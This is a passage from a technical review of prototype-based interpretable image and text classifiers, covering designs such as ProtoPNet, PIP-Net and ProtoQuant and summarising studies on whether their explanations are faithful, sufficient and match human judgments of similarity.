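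A second phase of training uses the class labels and sets more than 99 per cent of the weights between prototypes and classes to zero. The designer sets only an upper limit on the number of prototypes. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) gives this limit as 768 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional backbone. One of the published bird explanations uses three prototypes for the correct class. *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) reports that training needs only one graphics processor.

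*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists PIP-Net's accuracy on birds as 84.3 per cent with ConvNeXt-Tiny, against 88.4 per cent for the ordinary network. With ResNet-50, the figures are 82.0 and 84.5 per cent.

PIP-Net can also abstain. If no prototype relevant to any class appears in the photograph, every class score stays near zero, which its designers interpret as a sign that the object is unfamiliar. This safeguard can fail because the shares at each position must add up to 1 even for an unfamiliar object. The scores stay low only if those shares are spread thinly or go to prototypes that carry no weight for any class. An unfamiliar object that strongly activates a bird prototype would still raise the score for a bird class.

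PIP-Net has no projection step because it has no stored vector to overwrite. Users see training patches that strongly activate the channel, which are only a sample of what activates it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) rates PIP-Net the most interpretable model it tested. It also finds that the prototypes correspond to a single body part much less consistently than the original measure suggested, because that measure considered only the ten nearest training images. An auditor would need to examine more than the highest-ranked patches.

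### Several patches for one prototype

*This Looks Like Those* addresses the ambiguity of a single patch, seen earlier in the white pelican example. Its method, ProtoConcepts, turns each prototype into a ball in the latent space, with a learned centre and radius. Every training patch inside the ball illustrates the prototype, so readers can look for what the patches have in common.

The method caps the similarity score at its value on the edge of the ball, so all patches inside the ball receive the same score and any of them is an equally accurate illustration. With a radius of 1, a patch at the centre and a patch at distance 0.9 both score 0.69, whereas ProtoPNet would give the one at the centre 9.21. One loss term shrinks the balls to keep their contents similar, and another pulls several prototypes of the right class towards each training image so that the balls don't end up empty.

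ProtoConcepts is added to other designs and leaves the number of prototypes roughly unchanged. With DenseNet-161, a modified ProtoPNet kept about 1,980 prototypes and reached 80.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.1 per cent for the original. The designer has to choose a suitable starting radius. With a radius of 4.5, a modified ProtoPool had 188 prototypes left after empty balls were removed, and its accuracy was 85.2 per cent. Reducing the radius to 4.0 left only 61 prototypes and lowered accuracy to 81.5 per cent.

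The method skips projection. Instead, an auditor can run the displayed photographs through the backbone and confirm that their activations fall inside the ball. The auditor can also list every other training patch inside the ball, including any that the designers chose not to show.

### Vision transformers and clustered features

The designs above mostly use convolutional backbones. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduces ProtoViT, which adds prototypes to two vision transformers, CaiT and DeiT. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and repeatedly updates each vector with information from the others. The paper reports that ProtoViT is more accurate than other prototype models with transformer backbones and more accurate than the unmodified transformers. ProtoViT keeps projection,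 so each prototype still coincides with activations from a training image. However, these activations are less specific to the displayed patch than they would be in a convolutional network, because they can contain information from anywhere in the photograph.

Changing the backbone without changing the prototype layer can produce an accurate model with poor explanations. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained several older designs with DINOv2 as the backbone, a transformer trained on a large image collection without class labels. ProtoPNet with three prototypes per species reached 88.5 per cent accuracy on birds, far above its original results with ten, but in the examples they show, its heat maps mostly highlighted the background. With five prototypes per species, they also measured how much the highlighted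 regions of a class's prototypes overlapped, on a scale where 100 per cent means no overlap. ProtoPNet scored 12 per cent, so its five prototypes largely highlighted the same region.

Their own method forms the prototypes by clustering. With the backbone frozen, it discards background patches and sorts the remaining patches of each species into three or five clusters of roughly equal size. Each prototype is the running average of the patches in one cluster. Separate clusters for the head and the wing avoid a single class average that lies between the two. The method then fixes the prototypes and trains a small block added to the backbone to separate the species better.

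With five clusters per species, or 1,000 prototypes in all, the model reached 90.8 per cent accuracy on birds and 94 per cent on the overlap measure. TesNet reached 90.7 per cent accuracy with three prototypes per species, so the main gain was in variety. Without the later training of the backbone, the model's accuracy was 78.0 per cent. Without the rules that assign each patch to one cluster and keep the clusters equal in size, it fell to 9.3 per cent. Training took only six passes through the data, one to form the clusters and five to adjust the backbone.

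### Reaching ImageNet

Most of these designs target narrow tasks such as telling bird species apart. Of the ten designs that Janusz and colleagues compare, only three extend to ImageNet: InfoDisent, EPIC and their own ProtoQuant. All three leave a pretrained backbone unchanged and train only what comes after it.

ProtoQuant first learns a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that serve as prototypes. For every grid vector of a training image, it finds the code with the highest cosine similarity and moves that code closer to the vector. This stage doesn't use labels. The second stage learns non-negative weights from codes to classes, much as in PIP-Net. The codebook usually starts with ten codes per class, which brings the ImageNet total back to 10,000, although the designers can then keep only the most heavily weighted codes for each class. Freezing the backbone reduces the compute needed to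 train a large codebook, but not the time a person needs to inspect it.

Janusz and colleagues describe ProtoQuant's ImageNet accuracy as competitive with other prototype models. On birds with ResNet-50, it scored 82.5 per cent, two points below the ordinary network. They also say that, of the three, only ProtoQuant has prototypes grounded in the training data. This grounding is weaker than projection, which makes each prototype exactly equal to a real patch. ProtoQuant's codebook loss is the squared distance between a code and the activations assigned to it, which is smallest when the code is their average, so a code summarises real patches but need not equal any of them.

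### Accuracy and what an auditor can inspect

The table shows results on bird images. Each design's accuracy was reported by its designers, except PIP-Net's, which comes from Janusz and colleagues. "iNat" means that the backbone was trained on iNaturalist.

| Design | Prototypes | Backbone | Accuracy (%) | What a prototype is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | ResNet-34 | 79.2 | activation of one real patch |
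| ProtoPShare | 400 | ResNet-34 | 74.7 | activation of one real patch |
| ProtoPool | 202 | ResNet-34 | 80.3 | activation of one real patch |
| ProtoPool | 202 | ResNet-50, iNat | 85.5 | activation of one real patch |
| ProtoTree | 202 | ResNet-50, iNat | 82.2 | activation of one real patch |
| ProtoConcepts on ProtoPool | 188 | ResNet-50, iNat | 85.2 | ball around several patches |
| PIP-Net | up to 768 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | channel of the backbone |
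| Clustering | 1,000 | DINOv2 ViT-B | 90.8 | average of many patches |
| ProtoQuant | about 2,000 before pruning | ResNet-50 | 82.5 | average of many patches |

Only rows with the same backbone allow a fair comparison of designs, because ProtoPool's two rows differ by more than five points with the same prototype layer. Its ResNet-34 result shows that a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes can be enough for the same accuracy, at least on 200 related species that share many features. ImageNet's classes range from animals to household objects and may share fewer parts.

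Projected prototypes allow the same zero-distance check as ProtoPNet's, and projection need not reduce accuracy. ProtoTree projects its prototypes once, after training, when they are on average 0.002 from their nearest patches, and its measured accuracy stayed at 82.2 per cent. Anyone auditing ProtoPool should also note which species the source photograph shows, because projection may choose a patch from any of the species that share the prototype.

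The auditor can't make such an exact check on an average, but can measure its distance from the displayed patch and compare that with the spread of the whole cluster. A relatively large distance would mean that the patch poorly represents the vector in use. However, a projected prototype retains any background that affected the activation of its source patch, while an average would dilute it.

### The state of the field

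Elhadri and colleagues found 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet. They kept 53 that were published in 17 leading journals and conferences between 2019 and 2025 and that present, apply, evaluate or survey part-prototype models. Of these, 42 deal with images, four with sequences, two with text, and one each with graphs, sound, video, combined vision and language, and other multimodal data. Most of what is known about these designs therefore comes from work on images.

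The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and fell in 2024 and 2025. Elhadri and colleagues suggest that researchers may have stalled on hard problems without a clear direction, but they also give reasons to doubt the decline. Four of the five surveys in their collection appeared in 2023, which raised that year's count. Their search missed any work that does not cite ProtoPNet, and the database they used sometimes records the wrong venue. They also counted only papers at selected venues and left out workshops, so the count could fall even if researchers were producing as much work as before.

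## Whether the displayed prototypes are the real and sufficient reason

A ProtoPNet class score is an exact sum of matches, but users see only a few boxed patches with a score beside each. This display can mislead them even when the arithmetic is correct. The box may surround the wrong pixels, the match may depend on colour when the viewer assumes shape, and matches that the display leaves out may have decided the class. Prototype classifiers for text can also display an example that played no part in the calculation.

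### Where the match occurred

Each layer of a convolutional backbone combines neighbouring values from the layer below. By the last layer, a grid vector can depend on pixels far from its own cell, and sometimes on the entire photograph. ProtoPNet's heat map is an enlarged grid of scores, so it doesn't show these distant influences.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much a prototype's score can depend on pixels outside the box that marks its match. For each bird photograph in the test set, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew a box around the top 10 per cent of pixels in its heat map. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, using the network's gradients to find the changes that would lower the prototype's score most. If the score depended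 only on the contents of the box, it would not change.

They recorded how far the score fell, how far the box shifted, how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one, and how much accuracy the model lost. The shift is 0 per cent if the old and new boxes coincide and 100 per cent if they do not overlap. The table gives results for four designs with a ResNet-34 backbone, before and after a repair to the training procedure.

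| Model | Fall in score (%) | Shift of box (%) | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before → after alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 76.4 → 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 1.7 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 76.5 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 81.6 → 75.8 |
| TesNet, repaired | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 82.6 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 80.8 → 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 8.4 | 30.0 | 4.1 | 81.2 → 77.4 |
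| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 82.5 → 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 1.7 | 20.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 → 78.0 |

In the original ProtoPNet, changing pixels that the display presents as irrelevant could lower the top score by almost a quarter. With the VGG-16 backbone, the score fell by only 7.0 per cent, probably because each of its grid vectors depends on a smaller area. On car photographs, with no repair, the score fell by 28.4 per cent. TesNet was much more robust than ProtoPNet, even after Sacha and colleagues removed the special terms from its training loss. They therefore attribute its robustness to its similarity measure, which projects an activation onto the prototype's direction instead of measuring the distance between them.

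These figures describe a worst case, because the alterations came from a deliberate search for the most damaging pixels. An ordinary change of background, such as a different branch behind the bird, might matter far less. The benchmark shows that the outside pixels can affect the match, but it does not measure how much they contribute to it in a typical photograph.

The repair has two parts. The first covers one to six random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise, so that the network learns not to rely on distant context. The second runs each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's region blanked out, and penalises any difference between the two heat maps. This extra pass adds about 40 per cent to the training time. Covering rectangles adds almost no time and produced much of the improvement by itself. It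 reduced the fall in ProtoPNet's score to 5.0 per cent and raised its accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6 per cent. ProtoPool hardly benefited from either part.

Retraining does not help someone who has to explain a model already in use. Xu-Darme and colleagues left the trained models unchanged and changed how they drew the patches. One method, prototypical relevance propagation, works backwards through the network from the similarity score. At each layer it divides the score among the values that produced it, until every pixel has a share. The other, SmoothGrads, adds random noise to ten copies of the photograph and averages how strongly the score responds to each pixel across the copies. For both methods, they displayed the region containing the 2 per cent of pixels with the highest values.

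To compare the methods, they blackened the pixels each method ranked highest, in steps of 0.1 per cent of the photograph up to 2 per cent. At each step, they recorded the fraction of the similarity score that remained at the same grid position. A low average means the method found pixels that matter to the match. The table shows these averages for patches in test photographs, with a ResNet-50 backbone.

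| Model and images | Enlarged grid | Relevance propagation | SmoothGrads | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The patches ProtoTree normally displays were barely better than random ones. It produces them by enlarging only the best-matching cell of the grid, and the pixels in that area had little effect on the match.

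Badly placed patches can make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. By this measure, 51.9 per cent of ProtoTree's patches in test photographs showed background when they located the patches by enlarging the grid, but only 0.5 per cent did when they used relevance propagation. In one of their examples, ProtoTree appears to compare tree branches, but the better maps show that it also takes the bird into account. The same check is needed before concluding that the model relied on the green leaf that seemed to separate the gray catbird from the black tern.

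Even with the better maps from relevance propagation, the share of background patches in a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone fell only from 23.3 to 16.6 per cent, so some of its prototypes probably do respond to the background. The choice of method may have mattered less for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree because photographs cropped to the bird contain less background to highlight by mistake.

The size of the displayed region is another arbitrary choice. Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened up to 10 per cent of the area of the images that supply the prototypes. ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 lost 80 per cent of its similarity score before they had covered 2 per cent of the image, while ProtoTree and ProtoPNet with VGG-19 lost that much only when about 7 per cent was covered. A crop of fixed size will therefore be too large for some models and too small for others.

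Relevance propagation is itself a post hoc explanation, because ProtoPNet does not use it when it classifies an image. A designer who adopts it has a built-in explanation of how the matches add up and a post hoc explanation of where each match came from, and the post hoc explanation needs its own evidence. The deletion test provides some, but black spots are unnatural and may disturb the backbone in ways unrelated to the pixels they replace.

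### Which property of the patch mattered

A perfectly placed box would still not show whether the network responded to a beak's colour or its shape. Nauta and colleagues, who gave the example of the white pelican, proposed to find out by altering one visual property of a photograph at a time and observing how much the similarity score falls. They made five kinds of alteration:

- Hue: they shifted the colours.
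- Saturation: they averaged the photograph with its grey version.
- Contrast: they averaged it with a uniform grey.
- Shape: they bent it horizontally and vertically along a sine wave.
- Texture: they smoothed away fine detail with a denoising filter.

The local importance of a property, for one photograph and one prototype, is g − ĝ, where g and ĝ are the similarity scores at the same grid position in the original and altered photographs. If a match scores 3.9 in the original and 1.2 after a shift in hue, the importance of hue is 2.7. If bending the photograph lowers the score only to 3.7, the importance of shape is 0.2, so the match depends mainly on colour.

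The global importance describes a prototype in general. It is a weighted average of the local values over all training photographs k:

global importance = Σₖ (gₖ − ĝₖ) gₖ / Σₖ gₖ

The weights prevent photographs that lack the feature from diluting the result. Suppose a prototype scores 4, 3 and 0.1 on three photographs, and a change of hue lowers these scores by 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The plain average is 0.6. The weighted average is (4 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0) / 7.1 ≈ 0.90, because the third photograph, which lacks the feature, gets very little weight.

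Nauta and colleagues tuned the five alterations so that each moved the training images by the same average distance in latent space. Otherwise, a strong change in shape would look more important than a faint change in colour. This tuning makes the scores comparable, but it also partly fixes their averages in advance, so they are better for comparing prototypes with one another than for deciding whether the network as a whole relies more on texture than on colour.

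They applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 bird prototypes and a test accuracy of 78.3 per cent. Hue, shape and texture varied widely in importance from one prototype to another, while saturation and contrast had moderate effects throughout. Four pelican prototypes looked nearly the same to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue, and one on texture.

Some prototypes were misleading without this information. One showed a webbed foot, but its scores indicated that hue mattered much more than shape, and the best-matching photographs of other species showed red feet. Another appeared to represent a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its best matches in other species had dark and light stripes around the eye. In both cases the patch was real and the match contributed to the class score, but a user would probably have given the wrong reason for the match.

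The method can also reveal redundant prototypes. Of the 9,000 pairs of prototypes from the same species, 63 were identical and another 93 were very close in latent space. Most of the close pairs also had similar importance scores. Displaying both prototypes in such a pair makes one reason look like two.

Nobody knows the correct importance scores, so Nauta and colleagues tested their stability by computing the global scores on both the training and test photographs. They conclude that the two sets of scores do not differ significantly, but they report extremely small p-values, which would normally indicate a significant difference. With 2,000 prototypes, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference would have been more informative. The photographs of red feet and striped eyes are more persuasive, though they are selected examples.

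The five properties also overlap. Denoising a photograph can blur an outline as well as a texture, and a match may depend on a combination, such as a yellow stripe, that no single alteration isolates. But the alterations cover the entire photograph, so the scores do not depend on whether the box is in the right place.

### Whether the displayed matches guarantee the class

Suppose a model has two classes, A and B, with three prototypes each. Every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. The display shows the two highest scores, A1 = 4 and B1 = 3. The other four scores are hidden, and each must lie between 0 and 3, because a higher score would have been displayed. Class A's total could therefore be anything from 4 to 10, and class B's from 3 to 9, so the displayed scores are not enough to establish that the model chose A.

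Revealing more scores, from the highest down, narrows the ranges. Suppose the next two are A2 = 2.5 and A3 = 2.

| Scores shown | Limit on hidden scores | Total for A | Total for B | Does A follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = 4, B1 = 3 | 3 | 4 to 10 | 3 to 9 | no |
| also A2 = 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 to 9 | 3 to 8 | no |
| also A3 = 2 | 2 | 8.5 | 3 to 7 | yes |

Four of the six scores are enough, because B cannot exceed 7 even if both of its hidden prototypes have their maximum scores.

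*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which scores left out of the display reverse the decision. A model uses five prototypes to distinguish royal penguins from emperor penguins. In one image, the royal beak has the highest similarity score, 8, and the royal penguin wins by 115 points to 47. In a second image, the royal beak again scores highest, at 8, but two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, and the emperor penguin wins by 137 to 115. A display limited to the top match would give the same explanation for both images.

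Their remedy is the Abductive Latent Explanation. It is a set of facts about an image's activations such that every image for which those facts hold receives the same class. If the image is v, its class is c, the backbone is f and the whole classifier is κ, the requirement is

for every image x: if φ(f(x), f(v)) holds, then κ(x) = c

where φ is the condition that x agrees with v on the listed facts. The complete list of distances always satisfies this requirement, so the interesting explanations are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if anyone removes a single item. Earlier researchers had sought sufficient sets of pixels instead. That search needs automated provers that are too slow for realistic images, and a set of pixels is hard for a person to interpret.

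Soria and colleagues check whether a list is sufficient by testing the worst case it allows. For each rival class, they set every uncertain score to its upper limit if its prototype favours the rival and to its lower limit if its prototype favours the predicted class. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, no combination of scores within the limits can change the prediction. This check is quick because the class scores are weighted sums. The three ways of building an explanation differ in how they obtain the limits.

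The simplest method, as in the table above, adds prototypes from the highest score down until the predicted class is certain, given that every unlisted score lies between zero and the lowest listed one. This yields the shortest sufficient list that follows the order of the scores.

Another method uses the fixed distances between prototypes. Its explanation consists of pairs, each giving the distance from one grid vector to one prototype. By the triangle inequality, if a grid vector z is at distance d(z, p) from prototype p, its distance from another prototype q satisfies

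|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

Suppose a grid vector is 0.5 from a sparrow prototype, and that prototype is 4 from a wren prototype. The vector must then be between 3.5 and 4.5 from the wren prototype, so its similarity score for that prototype is between about 0.05 and 0.08. The distance to the sparrow prototype is therefore enough to almost rule out a wren match at that position, even if the explanation doesn't list the wren prototype. Ruling out a match in the whole photograph requires a similar bound at every grid position, because ProtoPNet uses the highest score anywhere in the grid.

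The remaining method combines several distances to locate the grid vector more precisely. A known distance from one prototype places the vector on a sphere around that prototype, and a second distance places it where two spheres meet. Soria and colleagues enclose that intersection in the smallest ball that contains it. If two prototypes are 6 apart and the vector is 5 from each, the ball is centred halfway between them and has a radius of √(5² − 3²) = 4. The vector's distance from any other prototype then differs from the centre's by at most 4. Each further distance shrinks the ball or leaves its size unchanged, whereas an extra pair may add nothing under the triangle inequality.

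For both geometric methods, the algorithm adds pairs until the class is certain, then tries removing each pair in turn and keeps only those needed to make the class certain. None of the three methods requires an external prover.

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes that the simplest method needed.

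| Images | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
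| CIFAR-100 objects | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

To be certain of the class, a user would need to read 239 scores on average for the bird model and most of the scores for the CIFAR-100 model. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, reports an average of 427 for a less accurate bird model, for which the top ten prototypes were never enough. In every collection with wrong predictions, those predictions needed longer lists than the correct ones, so a long list might be a sign that a prediction is uncertain.

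The geometric methods sometimes do better. CIFAR-10 images have only one grid vector in this model, and the triangle inequality explained correct predictions with 6.6 pairs on average, compared with 36.9 prototypes for the simplest method. For birds, it needed 671 pairs for correct predictions and 98,000 for wrong ones, which is every combination of 2,000 prototypes and 49 grid positions. A prototype's highest score limits its score at all 49 positions, so pairs and prototypes are different units. To compare them, Soria and colleagues multiply the simplest method's figures by 49, which gives 10,632 for correct bird predictions. The intersecting spheres method took more than two days on the four collections with larger images, and where it finished, it needed more pairs than the triangle inequality.

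Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet-style explanations for these models are misleading, but the averages do not quite establish this. Correct predictions for cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may well have been enough for many of them. The worst-case check is also stricter than the definition, which concerns real images, because it allows every hidden prototype of a rival class to reach its limit at the same time, even if no photograph could produce that combination. Any list that passes the check is therefore sufficient, but the check may also reject some sufficient lists.

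The lengths still show a weakness of designs that add up many small contributions. The two Lincoln sparrow matches described earlier contributed 7.0 of the 22.7 points for that species, less than its lead of 7.9 over Henslow's sparrow. A display could at least show how many points come from the matches it omits. The single-path version of ProtoTree avoids the problem, and models with few non-zero weights, such as PIP-Net, should need shorter lists because a prototype with no weight for any class cannot affect the result. However, Soria and colleagues tested only ProtoPNets.

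### Text classifiers with prototypes

Prototype classifiers for text have much the same structure. A language model such as BERT turns a passage into a single activation, the classifier compares it with learned prototypes, and in most designs a last layer weights the results to give class scores. Each prototype stands for a whole passage, so the user sees a training text instead of an image patch. *Proto-lm* (2023) presents such a classifier. It labels a sentence "very positive", for example, because the sentence resembles very positive prototypes and is far from the negative ones. The paper calls its explanations faithful because users can observe "the exact contribution of each prototype to the final output".

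Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) dispute this claim in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*. Their criticism carries extra weight because all three developers of Proto-lm took part in it. They also examined ProtoTex, which other researchers had used to detect propaganda, and ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from clinical notes. They found two points where the explanations differ from the calculation.

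The displayed prototypes may not be the ones that contributed most to the decision. Proto-lm and ProtoTex display the prototypes nearest to the input, but a prototype's contribution to a class is its similarity multiplied by its weight. If one prototype has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, and another has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 2, the first is nearer but contributes only 0.45 points, while the second contributes 1.2. With negative weights, a class can also win mainly by losing fewer points than its rivals, in which case no displayed match accounts for the result.

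The other is the text displayed to represent a prototype. These classifiers have no projection step, so a prototype remains a free vector after training. The display shows the training text whose activation is nearest to the prototype, but the classifier doesn't use that activation in its calculation. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its displayed text in Proto-lm and ProtoTex, on two datasets, and found a distance above zero for every prototype. The distance is smaller in ProtoPatient, perhaps because each of its prototypes starts as the average of a class's training texts.

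This gap also undermines the original evidence for Proto-lm. Its developers measured how much the prediction changed when they removed prototypes or kept only the selected ones. These experiments tested the learned vectors, not the training texts that a user would read.

The repair addresses each fault. The classifier ranks prototypes by weight times similarity and uses no negative weights. After training, each prototype is moved to the nearest activation of a real training text, as in ProtoPNet's projection, so the same zero-distance check is possible.

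Koulogeorge and colleagues tested the repair on up to five language models, from BERT to Llama-2-7b, and five tasks. On average, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point for Proto-lm and ProtoPatient and fell by about three points for ProtoTex. They describe the losses as minor, but some of ProtoTex's were large. On RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 53.0 per cent with BERT, little better than chance, and from 77.6 to 63.1 per cent with BART, another language model. But with Llama-2-7b, ProtoTex lost at most 1.3 points on the four tasks other than HoC, which concerns cancer research texts. Further tests of the repair on Proto-lm showed that accuracy also falls when there are many prototypes and few training texts to move them onto.

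As Koulogeorge and colleagues describe ProtoTex, its last layer receives raw distances, which grow as a text becomes less like a prototype. Without negative weights, a class's score can rise only with distance, so the prototype that contributes most may be a text that the input does not resemble. Displaying that prototype would be accurate, but a user who takes it for a similar example would misunderstand the decision.

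The repair ensures that a displayed text is part of the calculation, but not that a few such texts are enough to determine the class. With BERT, Proto-lm used 1,000 prototypes to classify sentences as positive or negative and 1,100 to classify the cancer texts. A user who sees only the top five has the same problem as the user of a bird classifier, because the combined weight of the hidden prototypes could favor a different class.

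## Whether people see the likeness the network reports

A prototype explanation shows two patches and a similarity score, and readers usually take a high score to mean that the patches look alike. But the network computes the score from activations, so two patches can score highly for reasons that nobody could see in the pictures. This problem would remain even if every box were in the right place and the listed matches were enough to guarantee the class.

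Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. Pointing out a resemblance explains a decision only if the listener finds the same things alike for the same reasons. If the network judges similarity on a different basis, the user would have to work out what the activations mean.

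The network's similarity scores can disagree with human judgment in two ways. The network may report a likeness that people can't see, in which case its explanation makes no sense to them. It may also give very different scores to two patches that look the same to people, because it is responding to something they have missed.

The condition is very strict, because a single odd pair of patches breaks it. For most purposes, it would only need to hold for the photographs a model is used on. It is also too weak in one respect, because a person and a network can both treat two patches as alike for different reasons, as with the webbed foot, whose hue influenced the network more than its shape did.

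### A head on the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on bird photographs with three backbones: ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. They then took correctly classified photographs in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head prototype to the bird's head, and searched for faint noise that would move the match elsewhere. If S is the set of grid positions where the match occurred and T the set where they wanted it to occur, the search maximised

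(average similarity score over T) − (average similarity score over S)

The noise could alter only the patches concerned, and it could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People cannot see noise this faint. In one published example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. It still named the right species, so an owner who monitored only accuracy would not notice the wrong match.

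They tested how often this works on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. The search counted as a success if it moved at least one of the five matches, which it did for 99.5 per cent of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. These rates include moves to any other position, even a sensible one, so they overstate how often the match for a head ends up on a stomach.

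The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that contain noise chosen to fool it.

| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on clean photographs (%) | Photographs with a movable match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | standard | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

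The defence lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and the search still succeeded for roughly three photographs in ten. But this kind of noise does not occur by accident, and Hoffmann and colleagues say the result is not very surprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to carefully designed noise.

### Compression marks as a hidden reason

Their other experiment involves no attacker and uses JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller but leaves faint marks that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed all photographs of those species to 20 per cent quality, and trained the three networks on the mixture. A dataset could easily end up like this if its photographs came from two sources.

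They then gave each network a compressed test photograph, noted the highest-scoring prototype, and replaced the photograph with its uncompressed original. The two look almost the same to a person, but that prototype's score dropped sharply. The scores did not all shrink by the same proportion, and in the examples they plotted, different prototypes often ranked highest after the switch.

The accuracy figures suggest why. All are percentages of test photographs.

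| Backbone | Ordinary training, ordinary photographs | Half the species compressed in training and testing | Half compressed in training, none in testing | Random compression in training, none in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 |

Compression marks narrow the choice from 200 species to 100, which probably explains why accuracy rose above its ordinary level. Without the marks, a photograph of a species whose training photographs were compressed resembles the uncompressed half of the training set, and accuracy fell by almost half. The explanations showed ordinary bird parts throughout, with no sign that compression mattered.

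The remedy, shown in the last column, is to compress each training image with a probability of 50 per cent, whatever species it shows. The scores then varied much less between the two versions of a photograph, though the problem did not disappear. Hoffmann and colleagues say that their defences reduce accuracy, but this one lowered it by at most two points on ordinary photographs. Recognising the need for it is harder, because the owner would first have to suspect compression.

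Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They say ProtoPNet's decisions usually make sense to people. Anyone can spot the mistake when a stomach is matched to a head, but a similar mistake in a medical scan would be much harder to see, and scans from different devices have different kinds of noise.

A network can be accurate even when its prototypes don't resemble the input. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) presents a bird classifier that explains its decisions with patches of cars and is still about 85 per cent accurate.

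### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on people using *HIVE*, a set of standard tasks for evaluating visual explanations. Amazon Mechanical Turk was used to recruit 950 people for 19 studies of 50 each. The researchers compared four methods: GradCAM, which draws a heat map over the image for an ordinary classifier; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions; ProtoPNet; and ProtoTree.

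In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds.

They also simplified the prototype explanations, because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matched patches without the weights. For ProtoTree, they saw the model's path up to the last two tests and made those two decisions themselves, which led them to one of four species.

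The table gives the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly, and guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | Correct prediction picked from four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

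Participants accepted wrong predictions least often from ProtoPNet, but they still believed more than half of them. If users judged at these rates and the model classified 79 per cent of photographs correctly, 84 per cent of the predictions they accepted would be right. So would 68 per cent of the ones they rejected, which means that a user who overruled the model whenever its explanation looked unconvincing would usually be overruling a correct answer.

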